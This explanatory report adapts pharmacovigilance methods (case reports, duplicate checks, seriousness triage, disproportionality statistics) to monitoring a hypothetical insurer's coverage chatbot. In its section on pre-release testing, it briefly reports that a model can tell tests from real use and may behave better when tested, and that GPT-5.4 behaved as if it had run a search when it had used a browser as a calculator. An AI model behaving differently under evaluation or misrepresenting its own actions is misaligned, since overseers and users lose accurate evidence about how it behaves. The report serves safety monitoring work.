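# What Skills Staff Need to Monitor Deployed AI for Harm: Lessons from Drug Safety Surveillance

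## Drug safety surveillance and the monitoring of deployed AI

Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harm, especially after they reach the market. The World Health Organization's definition, on its *Regulation and Prequalification* page, covers detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of medicines and vaccines. Regulators, drug companies and hospitals have done this work systematically since the 1960s and have developed methods, rules and training for it.

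Monitoring deployed AI is a much younger practice than drug safety surveillance. Many organisations now use AI systems that other companies built, and these systems can cause harm that nobody saw in testing. Someone in the organisation then has to notice the harm, find out what happened and get it stopped, but few organisations have staff trained to do this.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) defines an adverse event as any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A patient who starts a blood pressure tablet and breaks a wrist in a fall three days later has had an adverse event. An adverse reaction is a harmful and unintended response to the medicine, so a causal link must be at least a reasonable possibility. If the tablet made the patient dizzy and the dizziness led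 to the fall, the broken wrist is part of a suspected adverse reaction.

The guideline, which took effect in the EU in March 2026, also counts an event as a reaction for reporting purposes when a doctor or patient reports it unprompted, even if they give no view on the cause. This makes it easy to record a harm and leaves the question of cause for later. The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI incident, an event that links the use of an AI system to harm or near-harm, whether or not the system caused it.

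### Providers, deployers and an invented insurer

The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes.

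In a hypothetical example, a health insurer runs a chatbot that answers members' questions about what their plans cover. The supplier of the underlying language model is the provider. The insurer is the deployer, because it added its policy documents, wrote the instructions and put the chatbot on its website. The chatbot now holds a million conversations a month, and some of its advice is wrong. For example, it tells a member that a scan needs no prior approval, and the member later gets the bill.

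A real firm's legal position could be more complicated. An insurer that puts a chatbot into service under its own name may also count as a provider, and the Act uses another term, "downstream provider", for a firm that builds a model into its own system. For daily monitoring, these labels matter less than what each firm can see and do. The insurer sees the conversations and receives the complaints, while the supplier holds the model and can change it. The insurer's monitoring staff are the people whose jobs include finding, recording, investigating or escalating harms from the chatbot, and most of them probably have other duties too.

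### Why testing before release misses rare harms

Regulators approve medicines largely on the basis of clinical trials, which are small compared with the population that will take the drug. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) write in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, an article on applying drug safety methods to AI, that trials usually have no more than 3,000 participants.

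If a reaction affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* patients includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 and a trial of 3,000, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 participants. Even then, a single liver failure among thousands of patients would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible, since it could have many other causes. Once two million people take the drug, the same reaction will affect about 200 of them.

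The rule of thumb that drugs are seldom tested on over 3,000 people before approval is somewhat too strong, but the typical drug is tested on well under that number. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Before approval, companies had studied a median of 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. A quarter of the ordinary medicines exceeded 3,351, and vaccines had a median of 9,772. With 1,787 participants, the chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 reaction falls to about 16%, and with 333 to about 3%. The overall median also fell, from around 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on.

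Besides being small, trials tend to leave out very old and very young patients, people with several illnesses and people who take other drugs, and many are short. Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, won approval in 2012 after tests on 1,165 people, none of whom used it for longer than three days, according to the public assessment report. It left the market in 2020 because of a link to skin cancer. A three-day trial with ten times as many people would probably have missed the link too.

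Developers who test AI systems before release face the same problem on a larger scale. Test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Tests can also differ from real use, as trial patients differ from the patients who later take a drug. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, against about 5% of real ones. A model that can tell the difference may behave better during tests.

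Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to get round this by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was its use of the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. They also concede that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%.

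The insurer would see that failure about once every ten months. A more common failure, occurring once in 10,000 conversations, would appear a hundred times a month, but a pre-launch test of 3,000 conversations would miss it three times in four.

### From thalidomide to the WHO programme

Doctors reported drug deaths long before anyone organised the practice. In 1848 a girl named Hannah Greener died under chloroform during an operation on a toenail. After further deaths, *The Lancet* set up a commission that asked doctors in Britain and its colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia, and it published the results in 1893. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) begins with this episode, but permanent reporting systems were set up only after a much larger disaster.

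The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that the drug was sold in 46 countries and that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Reports of nerve damage appeared soon after the launch. Reports of birth defects followed, but at first people either failed to connect them with the drug or denied the connection. In 1961 two doctors, McBride in Australia and Lenz in Germany, independently linked the defects to thalidomide. McBride wrote in a letter to *The Lancet* that up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had malformations, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5%. Thalidomide was withdrawn from the British market that November and from most of the world's markets by 1962. The United States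 largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration, had doubts about the drug's safety and did not approve it.

McBride had seen enough affected births to compare them with the ordinary rate. A doctor who had seen only one had no obvious place to report it, and governments now began to create such places. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed a resolution on the need to spread information about adverse effects quickly. Britain introduced its Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting suspected reactions, in 1964. In 1968 ten countries joined the new WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring and began to pool their reports. *A Qualitative Study of Stakeholders’ Views on Pharmacovigilance System, Policy, and Coordination*, which deals with Pakistan, traces the WHO programme back to the 1963 resolution.

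The programme's database, VigiBase, held about 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025 (Panajotovikj and Mestres, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, 2026). More than 160 countries contribute to it (resource profile *VigiBase*, 2026). In May 2026 the World Health Assembly called on member states to further strengthen their surveillance, and its requests included developing the workforce.

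### The chain of work

This work moves from report to signal, assessment, decision and communication. A doctor, patient or company first records a suspected reaction in a case report, a structured account of one patient's harm. Staff at a regulator or company then look across many reports for a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. In the assessment they judge how likely the medicine is to have caused the harm, and how serious and frequent the harm is. The regulator or company then decides what to do, which may mean adding a warning, restricting who can take the drug or withdrawing it, and tells doctors and patients. In Europe every authorised medicine comes with a document for doctors that sorts its side effects by frequency, from very common (at least 1 patient in 10) to very rare (fewer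 than 1 in 10,000).

At the insurer, the chain might start when a member complains that the chatbot promised cover for a scan, and a call centre agent records the complaint. A colleague notices that eleven complaints this month concern scans, compared with one or two in a normal month. Someone puts the same questions to the chatbot and finds that its answers follow last year's rules. A manager switches off answers about scans until the documents are corrected. The insurer writes to the members who got bad advice and informs the supplier.

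The steps do not always happen in this order. Thalidomide left the market in 1961, but the retrospective study of pregnancies that Fornasier and colleagues cite for the correlation dates from 1973. Staff often have to make decisions before the assessment is finished. The steps also require different abilities. An agent who writes an excellent account of one complaint may be weak with numbers, and neither the agent nor the colleague who spots the pattern may have the authority to switch anything off.

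### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, coined the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring algorithms the way drugs are monitored for safety. By his own account, reported in Healthcare Innovation, someone at a research meeting in Portland asked how health systems would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning, and he replied that they would need something like pharmacovigilance, "namely algorithmovigilance". He was then president of the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, and he set out the proposal in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*.

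In *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, a presentation to a US advisory committee on health IT, Embí (2024) defines algorithmovigilance as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing adverse effects of algorithms in health care. The definition follows WHO's definition of pharmacovigilance almost phrase for phrase. His reasons for monitoring algorithms partly apply to drugs too, since even a trial with thousands of patients misses some harms, and what works in one population may fail in another. He adds that the data behind an algorithm carry biases, some of them unknown, and that doctors and patients will not trust a tool that nobody monitors. His own hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, has built a system that combines a monitoring dashboard with teams who capture adverse events and respond to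 them.

Later writers have extended the term beyond the statistics of model performance. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* also applies it to users' behaviour, complaints and effects on workflow. This broader sense is more useful to the insurer because most of its evidence will come from complaints.

Balendran and colleagues picked five practices from drug safety and proposed a counterpart for each in monitoring medical AI.

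| Practice | In drug safety | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Post-approval evaluation | Safety studies in larger and more varied populations, with periodic update reports | Tests on data from other times, institutions and clinical settings, and studies of how the system affects staff and patients |
| Case reporting | Patients, health professionals and companies report suspected reactions to central databases | Anyone in contact with the system can report, with details of both the technology and the setting |
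| Data standardisation | Common report formats and a shared dictionary of medical terms | Common vocabulary for describing data and models |
| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug and giving it again, then grading the link from "certain" to "unlikely" | Reproducing the error, then testing which component was responsible |
| Dissemination of adverse events | Product information for doctors and leaflets for patients | A document with each system's known failures and their frequency, and a public database |

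Balendran and colleagues do not report on any organisation that has tried the full set of proposals. They had hospitals in mind but say the ideas also apply outside health care. They acknowledge that AI systems differ from drugs, for instance because AI systems are far easier for a developer to update.

Compared with the chain of work, the list covers reports, assessment and communication well, but it has no separate heading for finding a signal among many reports or for the decision, which is likely to be the hard part at most companies. The article also specifies who should be able to file a report but gives little detail on who would read it or what that person would need to know. In practice, an organisation like the insurer needs to know which skills of drug safety staff its own monitoring staff can adopt and which have to come from somewhere else.

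## The case report: what makes an account of harm usable

Accounts of harm reach drug safety staff as letters from doctors, phone calls from relatives and remarks in journal articles. Staff turn each one into a case report, and any fact they miss at this stage is often lost for good. The rules for this work come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The current text is the E2D(R1) guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Companies in the EU had until 18 September 2026 to adapt to it, according to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026). An older EMA text, Module VI of its good practice guidelines, supplies the detailed EU requirements until the agency revises it.

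### Four things a report must contain

A company can submit a case to a regulator only if the case has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect medicine and at least one adverse event or reaction. Some other observations, such as an overdose or a medication error, can count instead of an event or reaction if local rules require companies to report them.

"Identifiable" means only that a specific, real person exists, and a single detail such as sex, initials or a rough age is enough. The reporter may stay anonymous as long as the company knows that an individual made the report. A pharmacist's report that an elderly man fainted after taking a tablet therefore qualifies. A letter saying that twenty patients fainted does not, because nobody can tie a particular faint to a particular patient, so staff have to ask the sender for details. A social media username is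 also not enough on its own, since there may be no real person behind it.

The four elements help staff confirm that a report is genuine, recognise the same case if it arrives twice, and find someone who can answer questions. They leave out much else, including the dose, the diagnosis and any proof that the medicine was responsible. When one of the four is missing, staff keep the information they have and try to obtain the rest.

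### Processing a report

Staff check each new report against those already in the database, because the same patient's reaction is often reported more than once. The patient and the doctor may both report it, or several companies may pick up the same journal article. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) cites a study of 141 reports linking quinine to a dangerous fall in blood platelets, 20% of which were duplicates. Common statistical methods can flag a drug on as few as three reports, so one or two duplicates can create a false pattern.

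EMA's database, EudraVigilance, looks for duplicate reports by grouping them by country, sex and age and then scoring how much they differ, but a person always has to confirm a match. For example, two newborns from the same clinic may both have a sore injection site after the same vaccine, so their reports can agree in every field even though they concern different babies. Staff merge confirmed duplicates under one master case, and EMA advises them to keep a record of suspected pairs that turned out to be separate.

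The next judgement is whether the case is serious. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, is life-threatening, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or causes a birth defect. Doctors may add other important medical events, such as convulsions treated at home. Seriousness refers to the outcome, not the intensity of the symptom, so a severe headache is usually non-serious. A reaction is life-threatening only if the patient was in danger of death at the time, not if a worse version of it could have killed them.

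Staff also judge whether the reaction is expected by checking the product's official information, such as its label. If the label mentions raised liver enzymes and the patient had liver failure, the reaction is unexpected because it is more severe than the one described. A death is unexpected unless the label specifically mentions a fatal outcome. When in doubt, the company treats the reaction as unexpected. Seriousness and expectedness determine how urgent the case is, and a serious, unexpected case must normally reach the regulator within 15 days.

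Staff then code the report using the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a shared list of medical terms arranged in levels from very specific to very broad. If a patient says she felt queasy, the coder's entry leads to the preferred term "nausea", which belongs to the gastrointestinal disorders. Coders can still describe the same case differently. One may code a rash, while another who hears about the patient a week later codes Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin condition that can begin as a rash. EMA therefore advises staff looking for duplicates to search one or two levels higher in MedDRA if necessary.

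Codes make cases easy to count but leave out most of what happened, so staff also write a narrative that a colleague should be able to understand without the rest of the file. It describes events in the order the patient experienced them, not the order the company heard about them. Staff keep the reporter's own words, avoid abbreviations and leave out their own inferences. A company may add its opinion but must label it as such.

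Few first reports contain all the information needed, so staff follow up, beginning with cases that are both serious and unexpected. A general request such as "please send further information" will probably yield little. The ICH text recommends asking specific questions, preferably on a form designed for the purpose, and recording every follow-up attempt.

### The reports that never arrive

Most adverse reactions never become case reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that counted reactions by intensive methods and checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies lay between 82% and 98%. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice studies and 95% in hospital studies.

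This review is twenty years old, and the studies in it used very different methods. For someone interpreting reports, the range of underreporting rates matters more than the median. If ten reports arrive and 82% of cases go unreported, there were about 56 cases. If 98% go unreported, there were 500, so no standard multiplier can correct for underreporting. Reporting also varies for similar conditions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, reached the national programme. It also cites a single Australian centre where staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

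García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why trained professionals don't report and found two reasons in most of them. "Ignorance", which includes not knowing how to report and believing that only serious reactions count, appeared in 86% of the studies. "Lethargy", meaning lack of time or interest, appeared in 85%. Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion appeared in 45%. These percentages are shares of studies, not of people. In the studies where ignorance appeared, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason.

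Most of this evidence comes from surveys that ask people why they didn't file reports. Response rates ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the studies described the people who didn't respond. People who never file reports may not answer questionnaires about reporting either. Still, the findings had hardly changed since the same group's 2009 review. Training increases reporting, but the effect fades.

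*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* also found that, of 50 health professionals who admitted they did not always report reactions, 33 gave as a reason that the reaction was already known. At the insurer, an agent who has heard five complaints about scans may not record the sixth, because everyone knows the chatbot gets scans wrong. Recorded complaints would then fall while the problem continued.

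If the insurer keeps the chatbot's conversations, it has a big advantage over a hospital, because it has a record of every wrong answer, including those that nobody complained about. But a conversation usually ends before the harm begins. The log shows that the chatbot gave a member the wrong rule, and only the member can say whether she relied on it. The insurer therefore needs to read samples of conversations to find wrong answers, and collect complaints to learn what happened afterward.

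### What an AI incident report should contain

Balendran and colleagues propose that reports of harm from medical AI cover the patient, the reporter and the harm, as well as the system's version, its hardware and software, how the data was prepared, any other systems that influenced the output, the events leading up to the error, and the work environment. They also mention latency, data quality and difficulties in using the system. They consider automatic logs insufficient because logs are hard to interpret and contain little information about the clinical setting.

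This list suits a hospital system that takes in a scan and returns a finding. A chatbot's answer depends on more things, some of which change from day to day, so a usable report on the insurer's chatbot needs at least the following additions.

- **Model version.** The supplier may replace the model, so the report needs the exact version, or the date and time if the supplier gives only a general product name.
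- **System instructions.** This is the standing text that the insurer gives the model before each conversation. If a colleague changed a sentence about scans on Tuesday, Monday's complaint and Wednesday's concern different products.
- **The full conversation.** An answer that looks absurd alone may follow from something the member wrote six messages earlier. A screenshot of the last reply is a poor substitute.
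- **Connected tools.** The chatbot may search policy documents or look up a member's plan. The report should include what these tools returned, because the model may have repeated a wrong document faithfully.
- **What the user did next.** Wrong advice about cover usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

The insurer can collect the first four automatically, but it needs to keep them long enough. A bill may arrive two months after the conversation. If the insurer deletes its logs after 30 days, the member's memory will be the only evidence.

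Standard terms are harder to find. Companies and regulators have no shared counterpart to MedDRA for AI, and Balendran and colleagues point out that even hospitals code the same data differently. The common vocabulary they propose covers data and models, but a deployer also needs separate lists of terms for failures and harms. In a drug report, the medicine and the patient's nausea have separate codes. In a chatbot report, "stated the wrong approval rule" is a failure and "unexpected bill" is a harm, and the same failure could also have led to a cancelled scan.

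### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a member phones the insurer on 7 April about a €1,400 bill for a knee scan and says, "Your robot told me I didn't need permission." The agent writes down her words and asks when she used the chatbot, whether she was logged in, and what happened afterwards. Her account contains all four elements because she is both the reporter and the person harmed, the chatbot is the suspect product, and the bill is the event.

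Two days later the clinic's billing office sends a letter about the same scan, which goes to the appeals department. It doesn't mention the chatbot. Someone on the monitoring staff finds it by searching for the policy number and the date of the scan, and links it to the case. Searching for similar conversations would have been a mistake, because dozens of members may have asked the same question and received nearly the same answer, and each of them is a separate case.

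The drug criteria for seriousness are of limited use here because nobody has died or gone to hospital, so the insurer needs its own. It might keep the medical criteria and add a delay in important treatment, a leak of health data, and a loss of more than €1,000. This case is serious under those criteria. The €1,000 threshold is arbitrary, but a fixed amount is better than letting each agent decide what counts as a large loss.

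To judge expectedness, the insurer needs an equivalent of a drug label, such as the list of known failures that Balendran and colleagues propose. Suppose the insurer's list warns that the chatbot sometimes omits exclusions. This complaint is still unexpected, because stating a wrong rule is a different failure from leaving something out, so staff review it first.

The narrative could read as follows:

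> On 4 March a 58-year-old member asked the chatbot whether she needed permission for a knee scan. The chatbot answered that outpatient scans need no prior approval. She had the scan on 11 March. On 2 April the insurer refused the claim because nobody had requested approval, and the clinic billed her €1,400. She has not paid. The reviewer commented that the chatbot's search tool returned last year's policy booklet, and that the current rule requires approval.

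A worse version would say that the chatbot hallucinated and misled the member into skipping the approval. It is shorter and sounds more decisive, but it names a cause before anyone has investigated, and "hallucinated" is probably wrong because the rule did exist last year.

Follow-up improves the case. When the agent phones back on 14 April, the member says that her son typed the question for her. She also says that the clinic's assistant had offered to request approval, and that she declined because of the chatbot's answer. Without her reason for declining, one could argue that she would have skipped the approval anyway.

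| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person affected | Woman, 58; name and policy number in a restricted file |
| Reporters | The member, 7 April; clinic billing office, 9 April (same case) |
| System | Coverage chatbot, with model version and version of the instructions on 4 March |
| Tools | Document search returned last year's booklet; plan look-up not used |
| Conversation | Full text of 4 March attached; the member's son typed |
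| Action taken | Declined the clinic's offer to request approval; had the scan |
| Seriousness and expectedness | Serious (loss above €1,000); unexpected |
| Failure code | Wrong statement of approval rule |
| Harm code | Unexpected cost to member |
| Cause | Not yet assessed |
| Added on 14 April | Who typed the question; the clinic's offer |

The old booklet is an obvious possible cause of the error, but no one has confirmed it. Someone still has to replay the conversation to see whether the error returns.

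### Cases that fit badly

Some members never learn that the advice was wrong. If the chatbot tells a man that his plan doesn't cover a scan when it does, he may go without it. He gets no bill and has no reason to complain. Drug companies must regularly look for adverse events on the websites and other digital platforms they control. The insurer controls its chatbot, so it can likewise search the logs for wrong answers. A reviewer who finds one knows first-hand that the chatbot failed but not whether it caused harm, and so should record a failure with unknown outcome. Someone can then check whether the man had the scan, and phone him.

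Near misses are easier, because the ICH text already covers them. If a pharmacist catches a medication error before it reaches anyone, a report needs no identifiable patient, though companies submit such reports only where local rules require it. An employee who spots the wrong approval rule while testing the chatbot is like that pharmacist. A member who gets the wrong answer but phones to check before her scan is closer to a patient who took the wrong tablet and had no ill effects. The insurer should record both, since doing so takes little effort and may reveal the fault before it harms someone.

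The case report works worst when a harm affects many people slightly. Suppose the chatbot understates the fee for physiotherapy by €5, and 8,000 members pay more than they expected. Each case is trivial and few people will complain, but the total is €40,000. Writing 8,000 narratives would waste time. Under the ICH rules, a statement about an unnamed group is not a case, but companies must promptly tell regulators about other findings that could change the balance of a drug's risks and benefits. The insurer could do something similar with a single record that contains the number of members affected, the total sum and a few typical conversations. It is also better placed than a drug company to remedy the harm, because it can probably identify all 8,000 members and correct their bills.

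A distressed user can formally count as a reporter, since patients may report their own reactions, but her case is much harder to handle in practice. Suppose the chatbot tells a member at two in the morning that her cancer treatment isn't covered, and she replies that she can't go on. She isn't filing a report, and she may not know that anyone will read her words. If a reader believes she is in immediate danger, the case is serious at once, and someone with suitable training should contact her before anyone completes the record or asks about what she typed. The record should include any confusion in her account and any despair she felt before the chat, in her own words where possible, but neither is a reason to leave the case out.

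If she used the public website without logging in, it may be impossible to find her. An insurer whose chatbot discusses illness should decide before launch what happens in such a conversation, because a review the next morning is too late.

### The skills that case work requires

Interviewing skill matters most at the start, because a call centre agent may have only one conversation with the member. Asking "What did you do after you read the answer?" leaves her free to mention the clinic's offer, whereas "Did our mistake make you skip the approval?" prompts her to say yes, and the insurer learns little. Agents also need to know that a suspicion is enough to file a report, since many health professionals don't report because they are unsure. A short form and a reply about what happened to the report also help.

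Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), who designed a government-level reporting system for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad or vague reporting duties can discourage reporters or flood the system with poor reports. They would start with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest voluntary. A company could require its agents to file a report for every serious case and mark lesser ones with a single click.

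Customer service staff may have to unlearn some habits to write neutrally. They are used to apologising, defending the company or closing the ticket, and all three tend to distort a narrative. Staff also need to practise coding as a group. If one person enters some of the scan complaints as "wrong approval rule" and another enters the rest as "outdated information", eleven similar complaints become six and five, and neither number may look unusual. Two people can code the same twenty complaints separately and discuss where they differ, which will probably show that some of the codes are badly defined.

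Triage by seriousness takes some clinical knowledge, because an agent can recognise a large bill but not necessarily a medically serious delay. Under the ICH text, people with both pharmacovigilance training and medical expertise should be involved in follow-up. An insurer may already employ nurses or doctors, and monitoring staff need to be able to reach one quickly.

The most recent change in drug safety practice concerns the handling of private data. The European Data Protection Supervisor audited EudraVigilance in 2023 and recommended a common policy on masking personal data that the database doesn't need (EMA presentation, 2024). EMA published the instructions in July 2025 (Caetano, *Updates on EudraVigilance*). Masking has a drawback, since differences in privacy practice are one reason why two reports of the same case can look different.

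A chatbot conversation is harder to mask than a form. The insurer can keep names and policy numbers in a separate file, linked by a case number, so staff can still phone the member. But the supplier will often need the exact wording to reproduce a failure, and that wording may include a diagnosis, a child's name or an employer. The question about the knee scan could go to the supplier almost unchanged. A member's description of a rare illness could identify her even without her name, and monitoring staff have to notice that before sending it.

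## The signal: finding a pattern in many reports

To tell whether a case belongs to a pattern, drug safety staff need many reports and something to compare them with. They use the term "signal" for a pattern that deserves investigation.

Under the European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX*, a signal can concern a new link between a medicine and an event or a new aspect of a known link, for example that a familiar side effect is more severe than doctors thought or mainly affects older patients. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which runs VigiBase for WHO, describes a signal in *What is a signal?* as essentially a hypothesis that usually comes from more than one report.

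One alarming case is therefore rarely a signal. The member's €1,400 bill may have come from a fault that affects thousands of people, or from an old booklet that the search tool returned once. Some single cases still deserve investigation. EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, serious conditions that medicines often cause, so that staff look at reports of them even when there are very few. The insurer could keep a similar list that includes a chatbot telling someone with chest pain to wait for approval.

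A signal starts an investigation but does not prove that the medicine causes the harm, and the investigation may find another explanation. Staff also have to distinguish signals from the output of their software, which can mark every combination of drug and event whose numbers look unusual. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) calls such a mark a "signal of disproportionate reporting", but "flag" is shorter and less confusing. A flag becomes a signal when someone has read the reports and thinks the link deserves investigation.

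### Disproportionality

A database of reports doesn't contain the number of people who took each drug, so staff can't calculate a rate of harm from it and compare shares of reports instead. If an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs, the event is reported disproportionately for that drug. The method assumes that the other reports cover a wide mix of products, most of which don't cause the event. The event's share of those reports then shows roughly how often it occurs among people who take any medicine.

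The calculation starts from a table with two rows and two columns. In this invented example the database holds 100,000 reports.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other products | *c* = 400 | *d* = 98,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 420 | 99,580 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the product's reports by its share of all other reports:

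PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (20 / 1,000) / (400 / 99,000) = 4.95

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (20 / 980) / (400 / 98,600) = 5.03

For a rare event, the two ratios are almost the same. The ROR has a simple 95% interval, e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)), which here runs from about 3.2 to 7.9. Nearly all of its width comes from the term 1/20, so the 20 reports on the product largely determine the precision, and the 98,600 in the opposite corner of the table have little effect on it.

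The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number one would expect if product and event had nothing to do with each other. The product has 1% of all reports, so one would expect it to have 1% of the 420 reports of the event, which is 4.2. The formula adds 0.5 to both numbers and takes the logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(20.5 / 4.7) ≈ 2.1

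An IC of 0 means the event appears as often as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio. The lower end of its 95% interval is IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2), which is about 1.4 in this example.

### Thresholds and tiny counts

Someone has to decide which values to flag. A widely used rule, named after the statistician Stephen Evans, requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product and event were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance level. The example easily meets all three criteria, with 20 reports, a PRR of 4.95 and a chi-squared of about 60. An early test of the rule on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain produced 481 flags. About 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came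 from the illness being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation.

Under other rules, staff may flag a combination if the lower end of the ROR's interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, or if the lower end of the IC's interval is above 0.

The 0.5 in the IC formula is called shrinkage because it pulls the ratio towards 1. UMC proposed it, according to *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib*, a study of a cancer drug, and it makes ratios for rare events less sensitive to chance. Suppose a database contains one report of an event for a drug when 0.01 would be expected. The raw ratio is 100. With shrinkage it becomes 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9, and the lower end of the IC's interval is −2.2, far below the threshold. In the worked example, shrinkage only changes the ratio from 4.8 to 4.4, because 0.5 is small compared with 20.

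The rules can disagree. Suppose a product has 1,000 reports in the same database and an event has only 50, three of them on the product. The PRR is 6.3 and the chi-squared is well above 4, so Evans's rule flags the pair, as does the rule based on the ROR. The IC is 1.8, but the lower end of its interval is −0.3, so the IC rule does not flag the pair. It would with a fourth report. Shrinkage thus saves work on coincidences but causes some delay when the three reports are the start of a real problem.

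Higher thresholds can also cause staff to miss real reactions, and how many they miss depends on which threshold they raise. *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio* tested the options in EudraVigilance on known reactions. Requiring a higher lower limit for the PRR reduced false alarms but missed many more of the reactions. Requiring more reports also reduced false alarms and missed few additional reactions. The European Medicines Agency's 2017 guidance also favors requiring more reports over raising the lower limit. It treats the choice of thresholds as more important than the choice of formula, because different formulas perform about equally well with suitable thresholds.

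### The same table at the insurer

Suppose the insurer received 100,000 complaints in six months. Of the 1,000 about the chatbot, 20 concerned wrong advice on approval for scans. The other 99,000 were about the phone line, the website and letters, and 400 of them concerned the same subject. The PRR is again 4.95, so scan approval makes up about five times as large a share of chatbot complaints as of other complaints. That is a good reason to read the 20 complaints.

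The PRR doesn't show that the chatbot gives wrong advice five times as often as the phone line, because a rate of harm would also need a count of conversations. Suppose the insurer fixes an unrelated fault, such as a broken link in the chat window, and the other chatbot complaints fall from 980 to 480. The PRR for scans rises to 9.9, although the advice on scans is as bad as before. If the chatbot instead starts making mistakes about everything and other complaints rise to 4,980, the PRR falls to 0.99 and the flag disappears, so a chatbot that is bad at everything can go unflagged.

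Disproportionality is still useful to the insurer because complaint numbers depend on so much besides the chatbot's quality. If members complain about the chatbot twice as readily as about the phone line, whatever the subject, the doubling cancels out of the ratio. It doesn't cancel if they are especially ready to complain about the chatbot's answers on scans.

### How often the flags are right

The European Medicines Agency recommends judging a system by the share of real adverse reactions it flags (its sensitivity), the share of its flags that are real (its positive predictive value) and the time it takes. All three depend on the database and on the list of known reactions used for the test, so they are most useful for comparing methods on the same data. Disproportionality has detected many reactions earlier than other methods in use, though not every type of reaction. Its flags become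 less reliable as a medicine ages, so the agency suggests that staff could spend less effort on older products.

Disproportionality is usually calculated from all reports to date, so it reacts slowly to sudden change. If a drug has had 500 reports of allergic reactions over ten years, 15 more from a contaminated batch hardly affect the ratio. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* (Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues, 2017) describes a method built at EMA for such cases. The method forecasts each month's count from the previous six months and flags the actual count if it exceeds the forecast's upper limit and reaches a minimum of three or five reports. If at least four of the six months had no reports, it applies only the minimum.

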